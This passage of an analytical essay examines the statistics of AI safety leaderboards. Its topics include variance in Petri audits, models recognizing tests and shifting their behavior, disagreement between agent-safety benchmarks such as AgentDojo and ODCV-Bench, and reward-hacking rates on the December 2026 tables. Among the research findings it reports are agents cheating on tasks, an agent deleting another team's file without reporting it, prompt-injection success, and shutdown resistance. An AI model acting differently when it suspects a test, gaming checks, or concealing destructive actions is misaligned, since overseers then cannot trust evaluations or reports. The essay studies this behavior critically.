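| 181 | 2 | 4 | 362 | 1.92 | ±5.3 |
| 121 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 1.90 | ±5.3 |
| 181 | 3 | 3 | 543 | 1.76 | ±4.9 |

Ten times as many seeds would cut the margin from 5.5 points to 4.7, and an unlimited number would cut it only to 4.6. A third auditor would cut it to 4.9 with 50% more transcripts, while spending the same money on extra seeds would cut it to 5.2. A third auditor would help even if the publisher dropped 60 seeds to pay for it. A fourth judge would make less difference, but it is cheap because it scores existing transcripts.

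For a fixed number of transcripts, the error is smallest when V_seed divided by the number of seeds equals V_auditor divided by the number of auditors. Here that means about 114 seeds and three auditors. The best split depends heavily on the variance components. If the auditor variance were 0.5 instead of 4, one auditor with 362 seeds would give a smaller error than two auditors with 181 seeds. A publisher who used only one auditor could not tell which case applied.

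These gains assume that a new auditor is an independent draw. A second GPT model would probably behave similarly to GPT-5.1 and add less than the formula predicts. Both January auditors came from the two companies whose models ranked highest, so an auditor from a third company would be more informative. The same applies to judges, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored its own transcripts and Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favor their own model family.

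### One run per seed and auditor

The transcript term combines two effects that the January design can't separate, because it has only one run per seed and auditor. A conversation may have gone badly by chance, and another run with the same seed and auditor would have gone better. Or the auditor may handle that seed in a way that always makes the target behave badly.

The total error is the same either way, since both parts average out over 362 transcripts, but the distinction affects what to do next. If 80 of the 100 units of transcript variance are luck, running everything twice cuts that term from 0.28 to 0.17. If only 20 are luck, it falls only to 0.25, and new seeds would be a better use of the money. A publisher could measure how much is luck by running a few dozen seeds several times with each auditor.

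The model-by-auditor variance, on the other hand, can be estimated from the existing design. Suppose model A averages 10 with the first auditor and 14 with the second, while model B averages 12 and 13. A looks safer with the first auditor and B looks safer with the second. Subtract each model's average with one auditor from its average with the other, and the variance of these differences across models should be

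2 × (V_auditor + V_transcript/181 + V_score/543)

The seed effects cancel because both auditors used the same seeds. With the invented components, the differences between the two auditors' averages for each target have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 1.2 if neither auditor were harder on particular targets. Anyone with each target's average for each auditor could make this check, so a publisher should print those averages separately.

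The estimate would still be rough. With ten targets, an estimated auditor variance of 4 would have a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 15.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates these components together. It gives every target, seed, auditor and judge its own effect, adds effects for combinations such as a target with an auditor, and assumes effects of one kind come from the same bell curve. A variance component sets the width of each curve. The model also shrinks noisy estimates towards the average, as Leckie and Goldstein did with schools.

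Researchers already use hierarchical models to evaluate AI. *LearnLM* (2024), which tested versions of Google's Gemini as tutors, had each expert rate each system several times. It used hierarchical regressions because treating repeated ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released HiBayES, a general framework for this kind of analysis. HiBayES fits hierarchical Bayesian models to test results that come in nested groups, and it was designed for small, expensive tests.

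A Bayesian version suits Petri's problem because it averages over all the plausible values of the auditor variance, from 1.5 to 15 in the example, rather than using a single value, and the models' intervals widen to match. But the analyst has to state beforehand which values seem likely, and with only two auditors that prior assumption can affect the answer considerably. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations, describes the Bayesian approach as appealing but uses conventional intervals. It also warns that people might ignore the uncertainty even when the statistics are right.

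A hierarchical model of the January data could provide some information about how two auditors differ, but very little about a third, because no statistical method can recover information that the design didn't collect.

### When a model recognizes a test

All five terms describe noise. Models can also recognize that they are in a test and behave differently because of it, which is a bias. If b_A and b_B are the amounts by which this shifts two models' scores, then

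measured gap = true gap + (b_A − b_B) + noise

An equal shift in both models' scores cancels out, as a judge's strictness does, but an unequal shift biases the measured gap. Adding more seeds, auditors and judges won't remove that bias, and a hierarchical model can't detect it, because every transcript in the data comes from a test.

The shift can differ a great deal, even between two versions of one model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A hypothetical third model that cheated 20% of the time with or without the line would rank ahead of Fable 5.2 without the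 line and behind it with the line. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a drop of 27 points is hard to attribute to chance, and the 95% margins in the earlier examples would not have covered it.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure the bias, because a model that is better at recognizing tests may mention them less. For the Mythos Preview system card, outside testers asked three Claude models to tell real work from the same kinds of task run in a test environment. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 66% of the time. When nobody asked, Opus 4.6 never brought up the possibility of a test, while Sonnet 4.6 did so 16% of the time.

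Anthropic also found that Claude models showed more awareness of testing than other developers' models in the April Petri comparison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, also found this awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6.

To make Petri's conversations more realistic, Anthropic added a classifier in version 2.0 that checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote many seeds to add concrete names and background. Together, these changes reduced awareness of testing in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the rewritten seeds also introduced opportunities for misbehavior later and less conspicuously, and some target models missed them. Those models took less unprompted action, so their scores improved for a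 reason unrelated to their judgment.

Some clues that a model is being tested are much harder to remove than others. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a more realistic test environment built on Petri. Claude models could not reliably tell ordinary coding tasks in this environment from real use. When asked, they could still pick out the alignment tests, because a task that offers a chance to sabotage safety research is itself unusual. An add-on called Dish, which came with Petri 3.0, also makes the test environment more realistic by running tests with the system prompt and software a model would have in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the tool that compares its models with its rivals'.

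### Measuring the size of the bias

A better approach is to estimate how much awareness of being tested changes behavior. Anthropic's internal audit, which Petri resembles, measures this partially. An AI investigator inspects the target's internal activity, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, but objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

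Those missing numbers matter for a ranking. If awareness lowered the misbehavior score by 20 points in each affected transcript, the average score would be 8.6 points too low for Mythos 5.2 and 6.4 points too low for Opus 5, so two equally well-behaved models would score 2.2 points apart. The distortion could be much larger if awareness affected one model's choices more strongly than the other's.

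In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined made worse decisions in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent runs into a warning or a restriction during a long task. Most people expect the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

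Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models only that a test was under way made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or a false one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told models that the test measured behavior, not just that there was one. Given both findings, a single correction for all models seems unworkable, because we can't assume either the size or the direction of the bias.

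OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) sets out three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively search for failures. It discusses models' awareness of being tested as a limit on how far the fixed tests apply to real use. The second approach includes simulated deployment, which *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations, keeps the opening of each and lets the new model continue from there. Because the requests came from actual users, the model has less reason to suspect a test.

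This could give each of OpenAI's models its own estimate of the bias, with its own margin of error. Extending it to a ranking across companies would be harder because each developer holds the conversations of its own users, who ask for different things. A fair comparison would need a common set of real conversations that every model could continue, but if that set were published, future models might learn to recognize it.

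## Four agent-safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A ranking can survive fresh scenarios, new wordings and a second judge, and still change when the evaluator switches to another benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a command line:

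- AgentHarm asks the agent outright to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud (50 tasks).
- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection (250 cases).
- InjecAgent tests the same kind of attack with other tools (50 cases).
- ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule (40 scenarios in two versions).

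The table shows how often each model behaved unsafely, so lower is better.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
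| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the worst model on AgentHarm (95% interval 60–84%) and on ODCV-Bench (56–76%), but the best on AgentDojo (34–46%). Claude Opus 4.6 is the best on ODCV-Bench and ties for worst on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, rank the n models on each of the m benchmarks and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, the totals are far apart, because the same models keep coming first or last. If they disagree, high and low ranks cancel and the totals are similar. The formula is

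W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same total. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94. They conclude that the rankings are "essentially unrelated".

### What unrelated rankings would look like

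For m unrelated rankings, the average W is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks' ranks is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.10 means an average correlation of −0.20. The p-value of 0.94 means that chance alone would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. A W this low is therefore slightly unusual even for unrelated rankings, which suggests that some of the benchmarks put the models in opposite orders.

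The scores in the table give a somewhat higher W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Both values are well within the range expected by chance.

InjecAgent accounts for most of the ties. None of its attacks succeeded against ten of the 11 models, and one in 50 succeeded against Grok. Li and colleagues had already switched to InjecAgent's stronger attacks because most models scored near zero on the ordinary ones. The benchmark clearly separates Llama 4 Maverick, which is not included in the calculation of W, from the other 11 models, but it gives almost no information about how those 11 rank.

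AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench have the strongest correlation of any two benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau of −0.53 (p = 0.016). Models that were better at resisting injected instructions tended to break more rules under pressure to hit a target. This correlation is not significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks, but with so few models, a tau would have to be about 0.6 in either direction to pass.

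### A scale that may be upside down

Three of the newest and strongest models score exactly 100% on AgentDojo, which means they obeyed the attacker every time. Li and colleagues say this is because very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but other results make that hard to believe.

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents a public version of the benchmark with the same five groups of tasks. In that version, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o, two much older models. On a related benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), no attack succeeded more than 5.6% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that indirect attacks succeeded much more often against GPT-5.4, at 58–59%, but only 9.5–12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat,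 OpenAI's own robustness score for the thinking version of GPT-5.4 was 0.998, where higher is better.

A reversed scale would explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score. Inspect Evals describes that score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which means the opposite. If the score actually counts successful attacks, subtracting it from 1 reverses the ranking. This is an inference from the numbers, and checking it would require the scoring code.

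Li and colleagues checked whether the AgentDojo ranking was consistent across four of its groups of tasks (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and found taus between 0.76 and 0.92. That is good evidence that the order is not noise, but the taus would be the same if every group's scale were reversed.

The conclusion depends heavily on AgentDojo's direction. If it is reversed, its tau with ODCV-Bench becomes +0.53, Grok is the worst of the 11 models on all four benchmarks, and W, corrected for ties, rises to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01). Much of that agreement comes from Grok. The other 10 models all tie on InjecAgent, and without Grok, W for the remaining three benchmarks is 0.48 (p ≈ 0.17), compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. So the data would show that the benchmarks agree about one very unsafe model, but would not settle the order of the others.

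Models with similar average scores can have large, repeatable differences in what they are vulnerable to, which reverse their rankings between tests. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had language models attack one another over several turns. In a task that required the agent to protect a secret, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. In another task, attackers tried to get a paper accepted by invoking made-up authority. They beat Gemini in 26 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A later run with 60 new attempts per model showed the same contrast. Across all the tasks in the main experiment, however, attackers' success rates against Opus (7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (9.5%) did not differ significantly.

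### How noise hides agreement

Even benchmarks that measure exactly the same thing will disagree if their scores are noisy. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

This calculation excludes Grok, whose scores are so extreme that they dominate the spread. The other ten models score between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, with a variance of about 29 in squared percentage points. With 50 tasks per model, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 17, so the reliability is roughly 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for ODCV-Bench. The square root of 0.4 × 0.7 is 0.53, so even if the two benchmarks' true scores agreed perfectly, their observed scores would correlate at only about 0.5.

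The observed correlation between the two benchmarks for these ten models is 0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.68, which includes both zero and the highest correlation possible given the noise. Li and colleagues correctly report no evidence of agreement, but 50 tasks and 11 models are too few to show that the benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety.

### Prolific's general factor

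Petrova and Burden reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Prolific's leaderboard. They calculated each of the 24 models' average score on each of the 37 behaviors, then correlated the behaviors with one another. The correlations averaged 0.54, and 95% were positive. If four benchmarks' rankings agreed that well, W would be about 0.65.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. To check that the first component was not due to chance, they ran the same analysis on random data. The first component of the real scores had a strength of 22.3, while random data produced one above 5.3 only 5% of the time. Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.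 Self-preservation, which covers how a model responds to being shut down or modified, was the only behavior that correlated negatively with it, and only slightly.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. One is that Prolific used the same judge for all 37 behaviors, whereas Li and colleagues' benchmarks used rules, a single judge or a panel of judges. If Prolific's judge favors certain models on every behavior, that favoritism would add to the general factor, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. The 24 models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.48 points on the 1–5 scale. Even if the judge's favoritism varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, it would make up only about 10% of the variance in those averages.

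Prolific's behaviors also overlap. "Deception" and "strategic deception" correlate at 0.93, and Prolific lists "privacy" and "privacy protection" separately. In most of the scenarios, a user pressures the model in conversation, so a model that resists in one will probably resist in many others. Li and colleagues' benchmarks vary much more in who applies the pressure and what the agent can do.

The range of models tested also affects these correlations. Prolific tested models from GPT-4o and Mistral Small to Claude 4.5 Opus, while most of Li and colleagues' models were recent releases. Suppose a general factor accounts for 54% of the variance in each behavior, so any two behaviors have a correlation of 0.54. Among models whose general alignment has half the standard deviation, that part of the variance falls to a quarter, from 54 units to 13.5. If the other 46 units stay the same, the correlation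 falls to 13.5/59.5, or 0.23. A factor that clearly separates old models from new ones may therefore be of little use for ranking the new ones.

The two studies also conflict less than their main results imply. The factor explains 93% of the variance in strategic deception but only 18% in instruction hierarchy (knowing whose instructions take priority) and 24% in resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The last two are among the behaviors on Prolific's list most similar to the prompt injections in AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both studies are compatible with models having a broad tendency towards honesty and restraint, and a more separate ability to resist attacks.

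Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the general factor's structure may be unstable because they tested fewer models than behaviors. Their 24 models also come from only nine companies, and models from the same company share much of their training. Developers may improve many behaviors at once, which would produce the same correlations without any single underlying trait.

### Capability and "safetywashing"

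A general factor could also reflect how capable the models are. Petrova and Burden compared the factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests, and found a correlation of 0.72. Capability would account for about 52% of the variance in the factor. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

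According to Petrova and Burden, Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ren and colleagues argued that such correlations allow "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. A score that would have risen anyway as models became more capable is weak evidence that safety research is working.

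Later results show that the problem depends on the benchmark. On MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, honesty did not correlate with general capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public hacking competition, compared two models that both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

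Sometimes low capability makes a model look safer. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B resisted indirect attacks better than OpenAI's newer models because it often overlooked the injected text. Li and colleagues recommend comparing models that perform equally well on harmless tasks, so that a model gets no credit for failing to understand an attack.

A leaderboard could adjust for capability much as school tables adjust for intake, by subtracting the score that a model's capability predicts. If both scores are in standard deviations from the average, then

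adjusted score = alignment − r × capability

where r is the correlation between them. Suppose model A is 1.3 standard deviations above average in alignment and 1.5 above in capability, while model B is 0.6 above in alignment and average in capability. With an r of 0.72, A's adjusted score is 0.22 and B's is 0.60, so B moves ahead. With an r of 0.40, the lower end of the interval, A's adjusted score is 0.70 and it stays ahead. The uncertainty in r alone can decide the order.

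The adjustment also makes noise matter more, because it removes about half of the differences between models but none of the sampling error. With the clustered standard error of 3.8 points estimated earlier for Prolific's pass rates, reliability would fall from 0.92 to about 0.83, even if r were known exactly.

Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to use should look at the unadjusted score, because an honest answer is just as valuable if the model is honest partly because it is capable. A researcher comparing how well two companies' safety training works has a good reason to adjust. But the comparison with schools is imperfect, because teachers don't create their pupils' earlier results, whereas a developer creates both its model's capability and its alignment, often in the same training. If that training improves both, adjusting removes part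 of what the researcher wants to measure.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new benchmark

Many readers want to know how a model will rank on a test that nobody has run yet. Neuhof and Benjamini build an interval for this from a model's rank intervals on existing tests. Suppose ten models have taken nine benchmarks, and one model's 95% rank intervals are 1–3, 2–4, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5, 3–6, 4–6, 4–7 and 6–9. The method then has three steps:

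1. Sort the best places (1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6) and, separately, the worst places (3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9).
2. Choose an error allowance a for the new benchmark, such as 40%, and split it between the two ends.
3. With N benchmarks, take the best place in position (N + 1) × a/2, rounded down, and the worst place in position (N + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up. Here those are the second and eighth positions, which gives an interval from 2nd to 7th.

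If a tenth benchmark comes from the same source as the first nine, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions in the sorted list. The chance that its best place comes before the second value is therefore at most 2 in 10, and the chance that its worst place comes after the eighth is also at most 2 in 10. Adding the 5% chance that the new benchmark's own rank interval is wrong gives a total error of at most 45%, so the model's true rank on the new benchmark has at least a 55% chance of being between 2nd and 7th.

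That guarantee is weak, and a stronger one needs many more benchmarks. With N benchmarks, the error allowance must be at least 2/(N + 1), so a 95% guarantee needs at least 39. Li and colleagues' survey of the whole field found 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave.

With their four benchmarks, the guarantee can't go much above 55%, and a model's predicted interval runs from its best rank on any benchmark to its worst. InjecAgent can't separate the 11 models, so each gets a rank interval of 1 to 11 there and the same predicted interval on a new benchmark. A benchmark that every model passes widens the predicted intervals as much as a real disagreement between benchmarks would. Neuhof and Benjamini show that two models can have the same overall interval for different reasons, one because its ranks vary between tests and the other because each rank is uncertain. Publishing each benchmark's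 intervals separately would let readers tell these cases apart.

The method also assumes that the old and new benchmarks are independent draws from the same population. This is reasonable for the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Neuhof and Benjamini built intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten, chosen at random. The intervals reached their intended coverage of 45% for every model.

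It is much less reasonable for safety benchmarks. Researchers often design a new benchmark to expose failures that the old ones missed, and developers can train their models against public attacks. In Li and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 40 benchmarks test either groups of agents or an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. None of the four benchmarks in their comparison tests either of these. A model's rank on those four could therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on a test of shutdown resistance, and the formula would not show this.

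### How the weights choose the winner

A publisher who wants one overall ranking has to combine the benchmarks, and the result can depend on how. Li and colleagues avoid combining theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 show what could happen if someone did, using only AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Gemini was safer on AgentHarm (6% against 20%) and Kimi on ODCV-Bench (30% against 45%). Four ways of giving the two benchmarks equal weight lead to three different results:

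| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 25.5% | 25.0% | Kimi |
| Average rank among 11 models | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Average in standard deviations, 11 models | 0.14 | −0.06 | Kimi |
| Average in standard deviations, without Grok | 0.39 | 0.88 | Gemini |

In the last two rows, each score is the model's distance from the benchmark's average, divided by the standard deviation of all models' scores on that benchmark. This is a common way to stop a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. But Grok's 74% on AgentHarm raises the standard deviation there so much that Gemini's 14-point lead over Kimi becomes small. Removing Grok makes the same lead large and puts Gemini ahead overall, although neither model's scores have changed.

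For two models that each win on one benchmark, the order changes at a break-even weight. If A leads by d₁ on the first benchmark and B leads by d₂ on the second, A ranks higher when the first benchmark's weight is more than

d₂/(d₁ + d₂)

For Gemini and Kimi this is 15/(14 + 15), or 52%, which is so close to equal weights that the order of the two models is practically arbitrary.

Other comparisons depend much less on the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.4 by 2 points on AgentHarm and leads it by 12 on ODCV-Bench, so Opus ranks higher unless AgentHarm gets more than 86% of the weight. GPT-5.4 is at least as safe on both benchmarks as each of the nine remaining models with complete results, so no choice of weights can put any of them ahead of it. A publisher could therefore name GPT-5.4 and Opus as the only candidates for first place without choosing weights, although other models could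 also be candidates once sampling error is considered.

The same calculation works for Prolific's leaderboard. OpenAI's four models average 4.43 out of 5 on robustness and Anthropic's three average 3.92, but Anthropic's models do better on the rest of the test. Robustness makes up 8% of the scenarios and would have to count for about half of the result for OpenAI's average to overtake Anthropic's. Publishing these break-even weights would let readers with different priorities see which parts of the ranking they can rely on.

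## The leaderboards of December 2026: repeated runs, few scenarios and rare failures

Between December 1 and 3, 2026, three publishers each launched a table that ranks models by how often they refuse dangerous requests or cheat on their tasks. The publishers were Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena; Gray Swan, an AI security company; and Artificial Analysis, which compares models from all the large developers. On two of the three tables, the leading models fail in only a few percent of runs. At such low rates, even thousands of runs may not be enough to determine the order of the best models.

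### Five runs of the same request

Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI models. The requests involve cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model should refuse all of them. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests ran in an environment with no internet connection, and other models judged whether each response had actually helped.

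On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. The report gives no error margins for these rates.

Each model's score comes from 735 × 5 = 3,675 runs, but these are not 3,675 independent observations. If a model with a 15% rate decided afresh each time, it would comply at least once in five runs with

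1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

of the requests. The actual average was 28.8%. The 56% is slightly too high because it treats all 15 models as having the same rate, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash shows the same pattern by itself. Independent runs would have made it comply at least once with 95% of the requests, and it did so with 68.3%.

So a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. A model that never complied with 70% of the requests and complied half the time with the other 30% would have an average compliance rate of 15%. In five runs, it would comply at least once with 29% of the requests. These figures are very close to Arena's.

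The correlation between two runs of the same request is

ρ = (variance of the compliance rate from request to request)/(p(1 − p))

where p is the average rate. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. For the imaginary model, ρ is 0.41. If the compliance rates vary smoothly from request to request (following a beta distribution) instead of falling into two groups, Arena's averages imply a ρ of 0.54. MiniMax's figures give 0.36 and 0.53 under the same two assumptions. A value of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess, though it is a rough estimate from published averages and not Arena's own figure.

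The penalty for clustered scenarios then applies to the five runs of each request. With a ρ of 0.5 it is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 3,675 runs contain about as much information as 1,225 independent ones. The same formula gives the value of other designs:

| Design | Runs per model | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 735 requests, one run each | 735 | 735 |
| 735 requests, five runs each | 3,675 | 1,225 |
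| 735 requests, 50 runs each | 36,750 | 1,441 |
| 3,675 requests, one run each | 3,675 | 3,675 |

Going from five runs to 50 would cost ten times as much and increase the information by less than a fifth. The table somewhat understates the value of repeated runs for comparing two models, because the scenario difficulty that both models share cancels out.

Some publishers base their error bars on repeated runs alone. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, labels the range between a model's lowest and highest run scores as a confidence interval. If a model failed the same tasks in every run, that range would be zero, no matter how few tasks there were.

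### Is Inkling really first?

With 1,225 effective runs, the standard error is 0.5 points for Inkling 2 Small and 0.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 4.8-point gap between them has a standard error of 0.95, so it is about 5 standard errors wide. Even if the five runs always agreed, leaving only 735 observations, the gap would be 3.9 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs of the 15 models requires about 3.5 standard errors, so the gap is significant either way. The other 13 models are no closer to Inkling than Kimi is. Sampling error can't explain Inkling's first place, though it could explain the order of the top two models on Prolific's leaderboard.

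That result covers only open-weight models, since Arena has not yet tested GPT, Claude or Gemini this way. It also depends on what counts as compliance. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. Counting those cases as failures would raise the average rate from 15% to around 40%, and the published averages don't show whether Inkling would still lead.

A different mix of requests could also change the order if some models are much more likely than others to comply with fraud requests. On average, the models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests.

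### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses far fewer scenarios to measure reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that passes the check for success. Its reward hacking table covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

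A model that cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8% across all 25. If it cheats in 27.5% of those runs, it scores 1.1%. The whole difference between Astra and Sol could therefore come from slightly different behavior in a single scenario.

If all of a model's cheating happens in one scenario, the standard error of its score across scenarios is as large as the score itself, which is 0.8 points for Astra and 1.1 for Sol. The standard error of their 0.3-point gap is 1.4 points if the two models cheat in different scenarios and 0.3 points if they cheat in the same one. Either way, the gap is much too small to distinguish the models. Even if the cheating were spread thinly over all the scenarios, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 0.8% and 1.1% would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model.

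Gray Swan publishes confidence intervals, which Faisal calls wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Assuming that Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% also has the precision of about 140 runs, the 3.9-point gap between the two models is only 1.4 standard errors. A scenario-by-scenario comparison might show a clearer difference.

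At the bottom of the table, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between either model and Opus 5.5. A buyer can use the table to avoid those two models, but not to choose between Astra and Sol.

### Why new scenarios matter more than new runs

Suppose Gray Swan added a 26th scenario and Astra cheated in half of its runs there. Astra's score would rise from 0.8% to 2.7%. If Sol never cheated in the new scenario, Sol would move ahead of Astra with 1.1%. Nobody could predict this change by running each of the first 25 scenarios a thousand times.

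Such jumps are plausible, because the same models cheat at very different rates in different situations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A leaderboard would therefore miss most of this cheating if it tested every agent alone, and nearly every model would score badly if the test always included a cheating teammate.

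Instructions also have a large effect on how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But for four models, an instruction against cheating increased the rate. If those increases are real, the choice of prompt can change the models' ranking. However, the 1,518 runs work out to one per model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under one prompt comes from 23 runs. At a rate of 20%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so some of the four increases may be due to chance.

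Kouremetis also lists earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In Kouremetis' own experiment, 37.1% of successes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. These rates don't contradict one another, because the audits used different tasks, models and denominators. But they show that a cheating rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

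The model that misbehaves most can still stand out across scenarios. *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* found that simple changes to the prompt changed the results considerably, and it describes such tests as noisy. Yet OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most across the scenarios, often after being told not to.

### A combined score for refusals

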